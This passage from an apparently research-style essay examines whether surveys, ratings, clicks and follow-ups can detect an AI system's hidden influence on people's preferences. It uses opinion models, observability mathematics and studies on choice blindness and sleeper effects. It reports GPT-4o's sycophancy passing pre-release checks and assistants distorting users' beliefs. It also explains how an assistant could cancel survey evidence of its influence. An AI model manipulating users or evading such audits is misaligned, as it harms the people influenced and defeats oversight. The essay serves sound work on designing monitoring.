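If φ is known and above zero, and the auditor also records what the neighbours express, the auditor can calculate the private opinion by subtracting the neighbours' contribution from the expressed opinion and dividing the result by φ. When φ is low, a large change in the private opinion produces only a small change in the expressed one. Suppose that φ is 0.2 and the neighbours' average stays at 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the private opinion falls from 0.9 to 0.4, the expressed one falls only from 0.34 to 0.24. A limit that keeps everybody's expressed opinion within ε of its baseline allows a private deviation of up to (2 − φ)ε/φ, which is 9ε in this example.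 At φ = 0, the expressed opinion does not depend on the private one at all.

This model doesn't include an AI system, so whether one could change private opinions directly depends on how it is added. A system that only posts in public acts through the opinions people hear from others, which an auditor can record. An assistant that talks with one person alone could change the private opinion directly, and its influence would be hardest to detect when resilience is low.

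The auditor also has to know φ, and expressed opinions alone may not reveal it. Ye and colleagues apply their model to Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity, published in 1951. A test subject judged which of three lines matched a fourth, after seven others, all working for Asch, had agreed on a wrong answer. Some subjects who gave in had come to believe the group, while others still privately knew the right answer. Suppose opinions run from 0 (certain that the right line doesn't match) to 1 (certain that it does), and the other seven all express 0. Ignoring the small weight of the subject's own answer in the group average, a subject with a private opinion of 0.9 and a φ of 0.1 expresses 0.09. So does one with a private opinion of 0.1 and a φ of 0.9. Asch could tell the two kinds apart because he interviewed the subjects afterwards.

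Ye and colleagues also offer a way to estimate how much people disagree in private when everybody conforms to the average of the whole group. The range of private opinions, from lowest to highest, is at least the range of expressed opinions divided by

1 − (φ_min/φ_max)(1 − φ_max)

where φ_min and φ_max are the lowest and highest resilience in the group. In their simulation of 18 people, the expressed opinions end up with a range of 0.161. The formula gives a private range of at least 0.163, and the actual private range is 0.346. The authors had in mind the detection of unspoken discontent, for which a minimum is useful. An influence limit needs a maximum. The model's equation for expressed opinions provides one, which is the expressed range divided by φ_min. With the simulation's φ_min of 0.199, the maximum is 0.81, a weak guarantee on a scale from 0 to 1.

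What behaviour reveals can also depend on what other people think. *Inference in Opinion Dynamics under Social Pressure* (Jadbabaie, Makur and colleagues, 2021) models people who each have a fixed inherent opinion, 0 or 1, and repeatedly declare an opinion that everybody hears. People are more likely to declare their inherent opinion truthfully the more often they have heard it declared. An honesty parameter γ, which is above 1, gives the odds of a truthful declaration when both views are equally common. Jadbabaie and colleagues prove that an observer can eventually learn each person's inherent opinion unless one side has a large majority. In that case, the minority comes to declare the majority's view, and the observer can learn only a lower bound on the majority's size.

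In the model's equations, the threshold is a share of γ/(1 + γ), or two-thirds when γ is 2. Inherent opinions never change in this model, but if an AI system could change some of them, increasing a majority from 60% to 70% would remove the evidence of what the remaining 30% think. A designer who tested the measurements when the majority was 60% would have found them sufficient.

### Individual changes that cancel in an average

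Platforms and pollsters often report averages or distributions over many people. Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, ask whether stable results of this kind can hide large changes in individuals. Each user in their model has a single opinion, which develops as

next opinion = α × initial opinion + β × current opinion + (1 − α − β) × recommended position

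In the simplest case, the recommender gives each user one random position and repeats it for ever. The user's opinion then settles at a mixture of the initial opinion, with weight α/(1 − β), and the recommended position, with the remaining weight. Suppose that initial opinions and recommended positions follow the same normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average opinion stays at 0 throughout. The formulas of Lanzetti and colleagues give the other results:

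| Weight of the initial opinion | Standard deviation of final opinions | Typical change in one person (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.14 |

When the initial opinion has no weight, the final distribution is identical to the initial one, even though the recommender has replaced every user's opinion with a random position. The rows for 0.1 and 0.9 have the same final distribution, but individuals change nine times as much in one as in the other. Even a poll of the whole population couldn't distinguish these two cases unless it tracked individuals over time.

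Lanzetti and colleagues also simulated a recommender that tries a new random position at regular intervals and otherwise repeats the one that has earned the highest reward. When the initial opinion had little weight, the distribution of opinions changed least in the settings where individual opinions changed most. This pattern faded as the weight increased. They scaled all changes relative to the largest one, so the results can be used to rank the settings but not to tell how large the changes are.

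In the overlap test, an average over n users counts as one measurement of n opinions, so opinions can change in n − 1 independent directions without changing the average. A recommender that personalises can move opinions in all of these unobservable directions. If a recommender instead sends everybody the same item and everybody reacts alike, the average moves by the same amount as each opinion, so the influence is observable.

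Opposite changes also cancel in Kanwal and Tran's constraint on average preference states. Detecting these changes requires tracking each person from the starting point. As the table shows, replacing the averages with the distributions of opinion among users at one time would not be enough.

Opposite changes can cancel out even for a single person if the limit applies to expected states. Suppose an assistant tosses a fair coin for each reader and moves the reader one unit toward either thrift or spending. Each reader's expected deviation is zero, although every reader moves one unit. Limiting the expected squared deviation would prevent this cancellation, because the squares of +1 and −1 are both 1. To calculate the expected squared deviation, though, a designer needs repeated data on the same people and a baseline for each of them.

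### Learning the model from data

These models have different implications for hidden influence because they make different assumptions about what influences people and what the records reflect, so a designer has to find out which assumptions describe real people. Kalman proved that data from the monitored channel cannot show which assumptions hold for the hidden part. Recommender research offers an example of what else is needed.

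*Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization* (Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender that balances engagement against polarisation and measures only clicks while it runs. It estimates each user's opinion from the share of recommended articles the user clicks, using a neural network that the designers first train on recommended positions, click rates and the corresponding opinions. Somebody must therefore obtain opinions in another way before the recommender can estimate them from clicks. The paper also assumes that click rates and recommended positions determine opinions up to a bounded error. The assumption is reasonable in the paper's model, where each user has one opinion on one topic, but it excludes the possibility of a hidden preference.

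The recommender also has to estimate how its own recommendations change opinions. It can do this only if the recommended positions vary enough, so Chandrasekaran and colleagues add random noise to them. This creates a dilemma for anyone who wants to enforce an influence limit, because finding out how strongly a system can move people in some direction requires pushing people in that direction and measuring the result with something better than the monitored channel.

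Even a single opinion can be hard to read from clicks. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, model a user with an opinion x between −1 and 1 who receives articles with a position of −1 or +1. The probability of a click is ½ + ½ × opinion × position. Chandrasekaran and colleagues use the same rule as an example but allow positions in between. A completely neutral article gets clicks half of the time, whatever the reader thinks. For a reader with an opinion near zero, the typical error of an estimate from 100 articles is:

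| Position of the articles | Typical error in the estimated opinion |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 0 | No estimate possible |

A recommender that switches to moderate articles to reduce polarisation therefore also makes clicks less informative about users' opinions. Unlike in a linear model with fixed matrices, the system's actions can change which directions are observable here, because the recommended position multiplies the opinion.

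Rossi and colleagues also assume that a headline influences users whether or not they click on it. If they are right, a log of the articles users opened omits some of what influenced them, and an auditor needs a log of everything the system displayed.

### Tests for nonlinear models

Most of these models are nonlinear, at least in how measurements depend on preferences, so the exact tests for linear systems don't apply to them. The usual substitute is to pick one state, calculate how steeply each present and future measurement changes with each preference there, and check the rank of the resulting matrix. If the matrix has full column rank, any sufficiently small change in preferences from that state affects some measurement, but the test doesn't cover large changes. The proof by Dean and Morgenstern uses this kind of test.

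Suppose a survey asks only how strongly people feel about an issue, so that the answer is the square of the opinion, and all opinions fade by a tenth each week. At an opinion of +1, the answer changes steeply with the opinion, and the local test succeeds. But someone who starts at −1 gives the same answers as someone who starts at +1 in every survey. If a system turned a supporter into an equally strong opponent between two surveys, the answers would not reveal it. They would reveal a slower change, because the opinion would have to pass through zero.

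The local test can also fail when the answer would reveal a change in opinion. At an opinion of zero, the slope of the answer is zero, so the test fails, even though changing the opinion to 0.5 would raise the answer to 0.25. A designer with a nonlinear model should therefore run the test at many states, including those that the AI system might bring about. The designer should also search for pairs of distant states that produce the same record.

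### The objection that there is no state to hide

All these models assume that a preference exists before anybody asks about it. Many psychologists doubt this and think people often construct a preference when a question requires one, using whatever the wording and the situation bring to mind. In laboratory experiments, people who choose the safer of two bets often demand a higher price for the riskier one. When choosing and pricing produce opposite rankings, it is hard to say which ranking the person had beforehand. A critic could conclude that a preference doesn't exist until it is measured, so an AI system cannot change it before then.

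One reply is to let the preference state describe dispositions. Its entries then stand for whatever makes a person construct one answer rather than another, such as memories, habits and associations. Choosing and pricing become two measurement channels that reflect this state in different ways. A hidden change is a change in how the person would respond to questions that nobody asks. It can still matter, because people face situations that surveys don't cover. For example, a reader whose trust in source Q has fallen may never answer a question about Q, but will react differently when Q reports that a medicine is dangerous.

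This reply makes the list of dispositions open-ended, since every wording and setting could add another, and no set of measurements could cover them all. The distance from the baseline then depends on which dispositions the designer includes and how heavily the designer weights each one. The designer therefore has to decide which responses the limit should protect, and defend that choice on grounds other than accuracy.

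The objection also points to a danger that the linear model leaves out. If people construct answers from what is on their minds, an assistant can change an answer without any lasting change in the person. Write h(t) for this momentary effect, so that the measured deviation is

z(t) = C e(t) + h(t)

An assistant that controls what people see just before a survey can keep all the answers at their baselines by choosing h(t) to equal −C e(t), even if C covers every preference in the model. For example, if the newsreader's index is one unit too high, a story about careless journalists on the morning of the survey might lower the answers by one unit and be forgotten by evening. Adding questions doesn't prevent this, so the designer has to keep the assistant from influencing people when they are surveyed.

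The critic is still right about matters on which a person's answers follow no stable pattern. No list of numbers will predict those answers, and a limit on the corresponding part of the preference state has no clear meaning. A designer can check for this by testing whether earlier answers help predict later answers and choices in other settings. If they don't, a limit would have to apply to what the AI system does, because there is no measurable deviation to restrict.

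### Measurements that change the person

If questions help to form preferences, asking them may have a lasting effect on those preferences. Reactivity is the change in a person's preferences caused by measuring them. In the simplest case, each survey adds a fixed amount g to the preference state. If the baseline comes from people who answer the same surveys on the same days, g appears in both courses, and subtracting one from the other removes it.

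If the comparison group answers fewer surveys than the AI system's users, the effect of the surveys looks like influence from the system. Suppose that each weekly survey reminds readers of the news and raises the trust index by 0.05, while a tenth of any deviation from the baseline fades each week. After some months, readers who answer every week are about 0.5 above readers who answer only once. If the assistant's users answer weekly and the comparison group answers once, an auditor would attribute this difference to an assistant that had no effect, and would find almost no difference if the assistant had lowered the index by 0.5. To measure the surveys' effect, the auditor can randomly vary the number of surveys among people who don't use the assistant.

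Surveys can also change how long other influences last. If stating an opinion makes people hold on to it, the index might keep 95% of a deviation each week instead of 90%. The effect of the same influence would then last about twice as long in people who answer surveys as in people who don't. Subtracting a baseline wouldn't correct for this, because A would differ between the two groups. A threshold that suits the surveyed readers may be wrong for the others the limit is meant to protect.

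In the model by Dean and Morgenstern, measuring a taste risks changing it, because users rate only what they have seen. For the user in the cookery example, rating one video moves the tastes by 0.20 if η is 0.5 and by 0.02 if η is 0.05. The tastes stay unchanged only if the user is completely indifferent to the item, or if the item is an exact match for the tastes or their exact opposite. An auditor who collects ratings of varied items therefore uses up part of the influence that the limit allows. When the AI system decides what people rate or when they answer a survey, these decisions are among its influences, and B needs a column for each independent way they change preferences.

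## What clicks, ratings, surveys and follow-ups miss in practice

We can't learn from models of opinion alone which changes in real people the usual records miss. The best evidence comes from cases where one measure of an influence caught a change that another missed. Because one measure caught the change, these cases can't prove that some preferences escape every measure. A gap between two measures also doesn't show that an optimiser exploited it, and many of the experiments come from psychology and involved no AI system.

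| Channel | What it records | A change it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in the product | Choices among the things that the system offers | One that affects none of those choices |
| Satisfaction ratings | Whether the person liked an exchange, soon after it | One that the person welcomes or doesn't notice |
| Direct survey question | The person's answer on the attitude that the limit protects | One that the person resists expressing |
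| Question on a related attitude | The answer on a connected subject | One confined to the original subject |
| Delayed follow-up | Any of these again, days or weeks later | One that has faded by then |
| Behaviour outside the product | What the person buys, writes or does elsewhere | One that has had no occasion to affect an action |

### Behaviour in the product

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update of GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update four days later.

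None of OpenAI's measurements revealed the update's sycophancy before release, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, OpenAI compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. The small group who tried the update seemed to like it. Results on prepared questions about mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness also looked good. The safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, and no test tracked sycophancy. Some staff who tried the model by hand thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI trusted the measurements over these impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

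The sycophancy became clear during two days of monitoring after the release, which included feedback from users. OpenAI gives no figures for this period, so outsiders cannot tell whether a new kind of signal revealed it or the old signals did once many more people had used the model.

The ratings in the A/B test were not an independent check either, because OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the rewards used to train the update. A model trained to earn approval will tend to earn it in a test too, whatever else it does. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. This is some evidence that optimisation contributed to the sycophancy. But OpenAI did not report whether users' attitudes or wants changed, so the incident shows only that a worrying way of influencing people can pass such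 checks.

Conversation text contains more information than usage counts. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week of December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic. They used language models to rate each conversation for its potential to distort a user's beliefs, to replace the user's own value judgements, or to take over decisions that depend on the user's values. Among severe cases, potential distortion of beliefs was the most common, appearing in 0.076% of all conversations, or about one in 1,300.

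Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use. An average over the whole product would therefore mostly reflect conversations where such potential is rare.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, about 720, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and some had acted on them. In another 0.018%, about 270, users had taken actions that conflicted with their own values, such as sending a message the assistant had drafted, which they later regretted. These figures are probably too low, because the researchers saw each conversation in isolation and could not count people who regretted a message but never came back to say so. Their first filter also discarded roughly a tenth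 of the relevant conversations.

Researchers can most easily find influence in such a log when the user recognises it and complains. Most users who had adopted false beliefs still expressed them, and the researchers could identify these cases only because a language model judged the beliefs false. A reader of transcripts has no such standard for identifying changes in values. If someone comes to care less about friends and more about work, the conversation may contain no error to detect.

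### Satisfaction ratings

A rating summarises a whole exchange in one number and reflects the person's preferences at the end of the exchange. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob would rate conspiracy theories highly once he believed them.

Sharma and colleagues also studied a second set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. A limit that relied on dissatisfaction to reveal harmful influence would have missed these cases or counted them as successes.

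Ratings were well below average for conversations in which users had made value judgements or taken actions that conflicted with their values. But the language model often identified these conversations by the user's expressions of regret, and people who have just expressed regret are unlikely to give a thumbs-up. The low ratings are therefore weak evidence that ratings can detect similar conversations in which nobody complained.

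The high ratings also need caution because users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated different replies to the same messages. Users may also have liked something else that tends to occur in such conversations, such as warmth. Subject matter doesn't explain the difference, since the pattern was the same in every subject area.

The same researchers tested whether a preference model, which predicts human approval and serves as a reward in training, would favour disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited such replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had a standard preference model choose among them. The share of disempowering replies among those chosen changed little as the model chose from more replies. On these artificial prompts, then, optimising for the preference model's score would do little to encourage or discourage such influence.

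Ratings also depend on who gives them. Between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate or severe potential became more common in rated conversations, even among those on the same subjects. The cause might be new models, users who had become more willing to confide, or a change in which users send ratings. If a better model makes fewer simple mistakes, users send fewer complaints about them, and conversations about personal crises make up a larger share of the rated ones. A limit on influence based on this rate could therefore be exceeded even if nothing had changed for the people it protects.

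### Direct survey questions

A survey can cover the protected attitude itself, even when people have no occasion to reveal it in the product. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) used a survey to settle a question that product data could not. They asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. Another 500 people then judged the opinions in the posts, and the writers answered a survey about social media.

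The side the assistant took influenced the posts, but this alone is weak evidence that the writers' opinions changed, because the assistant had supplied some of the words and a writer may accept a convenient sentence without believing it. Their survey answers also shifted, which suggests that their opinions did change. But they took the survey straight after writing, so their answers could partly reflect arguments that were still fresh in their minds (the momentary effect h(t) from the discussion of constructed preferences). A later survey would be needed to separate this effect from a lasting change.

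People may not notice when a writing assistant changes their opinions. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a later study of writing with AI, cites Jakesch and colleagues for the conclusion that writers are often unaware of these effects. Asking people "What do you think of social media?" can therefore reveal an influence that "Did the assistant change your mind?" would miss, but only if researchers compare their answers with those of people who had no assistant, or one that argued for the other side.

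Research on choice blindness suggests that people know their own earlier answers even less well. In these experiments, researchers secretly switch a person's choice and then ask about it. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018), 140 people in Sweden used a tablet to mark their agreement with 12 political statements on a scale from 0 to 100. The tablet then moved two of each person's answers to the opposite side of the scale. The experimenter went through four answers with each participant, including those two, and participants could correct any that looked wrong.

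Participants corrected 48.4% of the altered answers and accepted the rest as their own. They rated the same statements again on paper a few minutes later and once more about a week later. The table shows the share of answers that had moved to the opposite side of the scale from the original answer.

| Answers in the first survey | A few minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Altered, and accepted by the participant | 73% | 41% |
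| Altered, but corrected | 10% | 10% |
| Left as they were | 11% | 12% |

An auditor who showed participants their stored answers and asked whether they were correct would have missed about half of the alterations. The new surveys revealed the change because Strandberg and colleagues had kept the original answers for comparison.

The first row overstates the effect of the alteration. Participants had been less sure of the answers they later accepted than of those they corrected (56 versus 70 on a 100-point scale), and less confident opinions may be easier to move. A fairer comparison includes all altered answers, corrected or not, because the tablet chose at random which ones to alter. Within minutes, these had moved on average about 13 points further toward the false answer than unaltered ones had. After a week, the difference was about 5 points.

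Half of the participants also had to explain their answers, including the false ones. When they had accepted a false answer, explaining it raised the immediate shift from about 17 points to 26. An assistant that remembers its users' opinions could accidentally have a similar effect if it recorded an opinion wrongly, repeated it to the user and asked for reasons, though nobody has shown this with an AI assistant.

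The same laboratory replicated the results with 232 new participants. Elsewhere, the failure to notice switched choices has replicated better than the lasting change in preferences. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* tested choices between faces in Singapore and found a shift in preferences that lasted minutes but not days or weeks. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* and *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* measured how often people noticed other kinds of alteration.

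| Study | What the researchers altered | Share of alterations noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Strandberg and colleagues, first experiment | Political opinions | 48.4% |
| *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations* | Choices between faces | 16.9% at once |
| *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness* | Decisions about identification | 18.9% at once, 60.9% by the end |
| *Memory impairment is not sufficient* | Ratings | 40.5% |

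In the third row, most of the people who noticed did not say so at the time, which shows how much depends on when and how researchers ask. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* argues from pupil measurements and behaviour that many participants detect the switch but don't report it. If so, spoken reports underestimate what people notice, which weakens the claim that participants are blind to the switch. An auditor would still receive a confirmation of an answer that the person never gave.

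### Questions on related attitudes

An attempt to influence one attitude can also change a different one instead. In an experiment that Alvaro and Crano published in 1997, people read a message against letting gay people serve in the armed forces. When the message came from a minority within the readers' own group, their opinions on that subject stayed the same, but their opinions on gun control became more conservative. A survey that asked only about military service would have recorded no influence. The researchers found the change because they also asked about gun control, which the message never mentioned.

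Crano's explanation is that people give a dissenting member of their own group a lenient hearing. They don't argue back hard, so the message has some effect, but they also don't want to side openly with the dissenter. The effect appears instead in a related attitude, where agreeing with the message doesn't feel like giving in. In the linear model, the message shifts a combination of attitudes that barely affects the answer to the direct question.

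Research beyond this experiment also supports the idea that direct questions can understate influence from a source people don't want to agree with. In *Self definition defensive processing and influence*, Wood, Pool and colleagues (1996) found that people agreed with a disliked minority less on questions directly related to its appeal than on less direct ones. In earlier studies they summarised, majorities had more influence than minorities on direct questions, even when people answered in private. Minorities did better on indirect questions, where people were less aware that an answer might align them with the minority. These findings are weaker support for the specific jump from one political subject to another.

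Whether the pattern extends to AI systems is uncertain. An assistant is not a dissenting member of the user's group, and many users may not mind agreeing with it. The most plausible parallel is a user who distrusts AI and refuses to concede the point after reading a persuasive answer. For that user, a direct question could be the least sensitive way to detect the answer's influence.

The main difficulty with related questions is choosing them. An auditor studying a message about military service might not think to ask about gun control. Asking about everything produces more false alarms. With 20 independent questions and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Auditors can limit this by naming a few related attitudes in advance, or by using one group of people to find a promising question and a second group to test it.

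### Delayed follow-ups

Most influence fades, so an early measurement usually shows more than a late one. The exception is the sleeper effect, in which a message persuades people more after some time than it did at first. Researchers first reported it after showing US soldiers a propaganda film during the Second World War. The difference in opinion between soldiers who had seen the film and those who had not was larger after nine weeks than after five days.

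The usual experiment pairs a persuasive message with a reason to distrust it, such as a dubious source. At first, the distrust cancels the effect of the message. *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) proposed that the two effects fade at different rates. If the distrust fades faster, agreement starts at its baseline and rises later. An immediate survey would show no change, although both effects are already present.

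Attempts to replicate the sleeper effect have had mixed results. A 1973 review found the effect so unreliable that it advised researchers to stop looking for it. Pratkanis and colleagues called it notoriously difficult to obtain, then ran 17 experiments and found conditions under which it appeared reliably. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 data sets and expressed the change from the first survey to a later one in standard deviations, the usual unit for comparing studies with different scales.

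| What people received | Average change over time |
|---|---|
| A message with a reason to trust it | −0.21 |
| A message with a reason to distrust it | +0.08 |
| No message | +0.08 |

People who received a message they had reason to distrust became slightly more persuaded over time, but people who received no message shifted by the same amount. On average, then, the studies show that the distrusted message's effect persisted while the effect of trusted messages declined, not that the distrusted message caused a delayed rise. An auditor who followed up only the people who had received a message would have mistaken ordinary drift for delayed influence.

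Averages conceal large differences between the experiments. In a 1978 experiment, agreement with a message for a four-day working week rose by 0.44 standard deviations, while agreement with one about traffic rules didn't change. Kumkale and Albarracín found the effect mainly when the reason for distrust came after the message and people had been able and willing to think about the arguments. It was also stronger when the first survey had shown little or no persuasion. That last condition is the main problem for an influence limit, because people who show little or no persuasion appear to be at their baseline.

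In *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators*, Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento (2016) later described a second kind of sleeper effect, in which weak arguments from a trusted source become more persuasive over time. This version may apply better to an assistant that users trust, though the experiments did not test one.

Many of the older studies were too small to settle the matter. The group that received a message with a reason to distrust it typically had 27 people. Kumkale and Albarracín estimated a correlation of 0.42 between early and late answers. With that correlation, a study needs about 230 people who answer twice to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.2 standard deviations, and more to compare that change with a control group's.

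Follow-ups also lose people. In the second experiment by Strandberg and colleagues, 32 of the 264 people recruited failed to return after a week or had faulty equipment. An AI system's influence could affect who returns, for example if users who have grown dependent on an assistant are more willing to answer questions about it. The remaining answers would then misrepresent the group even if each one were accurate.

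### Behaviour outside the product

A limit on influence is often meant to protect what people do outside the product, which the AI system controls less than what they do inside it. Data on this outside behaviour is also the hardest to obtain. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, some users had ended relationships, cancelled subscriptions or confronted supposed conspirators after the assistant endorsed false beliefs. The researchers knew of these actions only because users returned to the chat and mentioned them.

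In a choice blindness experiment before a Swedish general election, false feedback on a political survey changed people's stated voting intentions as well as their opinions. But a stated intention is still a survey answer, and the secret ballot prevents anyone from checking it against how the person voted.

With companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, one outcome can improve while another gets worse. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises research by Liu and colleagues, who identified a group of "satisfied dependents" among users who reported less loneliness but scored higher on problematic use. Someone who measured only loneliness would count them as a success. The finding describes a type of user, so it doesn't establish that the chatbot caused either outcome. People prone to heavy use may differ from others to begin with.

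Another study in the same summary, by Laestadius and colleagues, looked at users of Replika, a popular companion chatbot. Users reported intense feelings of loss when the company abruptly changed or ended their relationship with the bot. Before such a change, a daily conversation looks the same in the usage log whether the person enjoys it or depends on it. The interruption reveals the difference, but a designer could hardly use it as a routine test because it causes the distress it measures.

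Randomised studies can account for differences between people who choose to use a chatbot and those who don't. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) measured four outcomes: loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Its premise was that the amount of use alone cannot explain how people fare. This matters for setting a limit on influence, because two people with identical usage logs may have moved in different directions.

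*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) included a comparison that most product data lack. It assigned people to either chat with Replika or play word games for three weeks, and asked about their social lives and relationships. A follow-up four weeks after the study ended checked how far each group had continued its activity. People may continue any daily activity out of habit, so continued use of the chatbot indicates something particular to the chatbot only if it exceeds continued use of the games. The researchers predicted that it would not. The follow-up shows what people choose to do once nobody requires the activity, but it cannot show whether the chatbot has displaced a friend.

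### What a null result can mean

During the 2020 US election campaign, academic researchers working with Meta changed what consenting users saw on Facebook and Instagram for about three months. In one experiment, they showed posts in chronological order instead of letting the platform's algorithm rank them. Users saw different content and spent less time on the platforms, but the change had no measurable effect on political polarisation or the other main attitudes in the surveys.

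The straightforward reading is that the ranking had little effect on these attitudes over those months. This reading deserves weight because the researchers assigned people at random and confirmed that their feeds changed. But the experiment doesn't show that social media has no influence on people. Both groups kept using the platform, so any influence shared by the two kinds of feed would not show up in the comparison. In the language of influence limits, the experiment measured deviation from a chronological feed, and using no feed at all as the baseline could give a different answer.

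A null result could also mean that the surveys asked the wrong questions. Several checks help distinguish this from a true absence of change, and the simplest is to report the largest effect the data cannot rule out. If a study would probably have missed a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, it is no evidence against a shift of 0.1.

Researchers can also test the questions by exposing a random subgroup to an influence known to work, such as a strong argument on the subject. If the subgroup's answers don't change, the questions are too insensitive and the null result means little. A shift in the answers would show that the questions can detect that kind of change, though perhaps not one that people are reluctant to express. Questions on related attitudes, a second survey some weeks later and records of actual choices would detect some of the changes that the original questions miss, provided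 the researchers choose these measures before seeing the data.

Opposite changes in different people are harder to rule out. Suppose an influence moves half of a group 0.2 standard deviations one way and the other half the same distance the other way. The average stays the same, but individual changes become slightly more spread out than in a control group. With the correlation of 0.42 between early and late answers, and normally distributed answers, a study would need about 27,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the extra spread. If everybody had moved the same way, about 450 per group would have been enough. Opposite changes are much easier to detect if researchers can predict who will move in which direction, for example by party, and analyse those people separately.

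A search of transcripts can miss this influence for similar reasons. Sharma and colleagues found no case among their 1.5 million conversations in which a user had clearly adopted a value judgement that conflicted with the user's own values. They warned that this didn't prove it never happened, since their method depended on users recognising the harm within the same conversation. Their second sample, made up of rated conversations, did include such cases. To find people who never recognise the change, researchers would have to ask people about their values before and after they use the assistant, and compare them with people who don't use it.

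## Choosing a set of measurements

Since every channel misses some changes, an influence limit needs several channels that miss different ones. A designer can choose them in seven steps:

1. List the preferences that the limit is meant to protect.
2. List the independent ways in which the AI system can influence people.
3. For each candidate set of channels, calculate which reachable directions the channels never show.
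4. Test the remaining sets for strong observability, which allows for influence that continues.
5. Calculate how small a change each remaining set can reveal, given the errors in the measurements.
6. Compare the costs of the sets that pass, including people's time and privacy.
7. Start again when the product, its users or the questions change.

The third step is a quick filter, because any set that fails it also fails the fourth. The calculation also gives the hidden direction, so the designer can add a question whose answer changes when a person moves in that direction.

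Leaving out of the second list an influence that the system has is a worse mistake than including one it doesn't have. An extra influence may add an unnecessary question to the survey, but if the designer omits a real one, a set of channels can pass every test and still miss what that influence does.

### A second question for the newsreader

For the reader of two news sources, the hidden direction is a rise in trust in P matched by a fall in trust in Q. A question about P alone responds to it. With this question next to the index, the measurement matrix becomes

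C = [ 1, 1 ; 1, 0 ]

The answer about P gives p, and subtracting p from the index gives q. Each week's answers alone now determine both trusts, so no further influence can cancel the evidence. The measurements can therefore show both kinds of nudge, at any fading rates.

Asking for the index twice a week would take the same number of answers, but it would give the auditor only more data about the sum of the two trusts, and none about their difference. In steps of half a week, each trust keeps 95% of its deviation, so C is (1, 1) and CA is (0.95, 0.95), again a multiple of C. Extra index values would help if the trusts faded at different rates and the assistant could act only once a week, because the trusts would then fade by different amounts between values. But an assistant in daily use can cancel that difference too.

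The choice of second question also affects how small a change the survey can reveal. Suppose that every answer has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, and that the reader stays at a fixed distance from the baseline for a year. With the same rates of false alarms and detection as before (5% and 80%), the smallest distance that the answers can reveal in the least visible direction is:

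| Two answers each week | Smallest detectable distance |
|---|---|
| The index, twice | No distance is large enough |
| The index and trust in P | 0.56 |
| Trust in P and trust in Q | 0.35 |
| The index and how much more the reader trusts P than Q | 0.24 |

The last option does best because the two answers respond to perpendicular directions. The ranking could change if people answered the comparison less accurately than a question about one source.

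Now suppose that the reader also follows a third source, R, which neither question mentions. With r as the deviation in trust in R, the matrix is

C = [ 1, 1, 0 ; 1, 0, 0 ]

The column of zeros means that trust in R affects neither answer. If the assistant can change trust in R without changing anything else, no threshold on these two answers limits how large that change can be.

A link between the sources would not be enough to fix this. If each unit of trust in R lowered trust in P by 0.1 a week, a change in R would eventually affect both answers, and the set would pass the third step. It would still fail the fourth, because the assistant has three independent influences and the survey has only two channels. The assistant could change trust in R and cancel the effect on P by adding 0.1 to trust in P each week for each unit of that change. Fixing this requires a question that responds to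 R directly.

### Recovering only the protected preferences

There will always be a fourth source, and a designer cannot ask about everything. But if the limit protects only trust in P and Q, the two questions are enough, even if the assistant changes the person's trust in R.

Control theorists call the general idea functional observability. Collect the protected combinations of preferences as the rows of a matrix F, so that F e is the part of the deviation that matters. In Montanari, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks*, the condition for recovering F e from the measurements, when the influences are known, is

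rank [ O ; F ] = rank O

where O is the observability matrix, the stack of C, CA, CA² and so on. The ranks are equal when every protected combination is already a combination of things that the measurements reveal over time.

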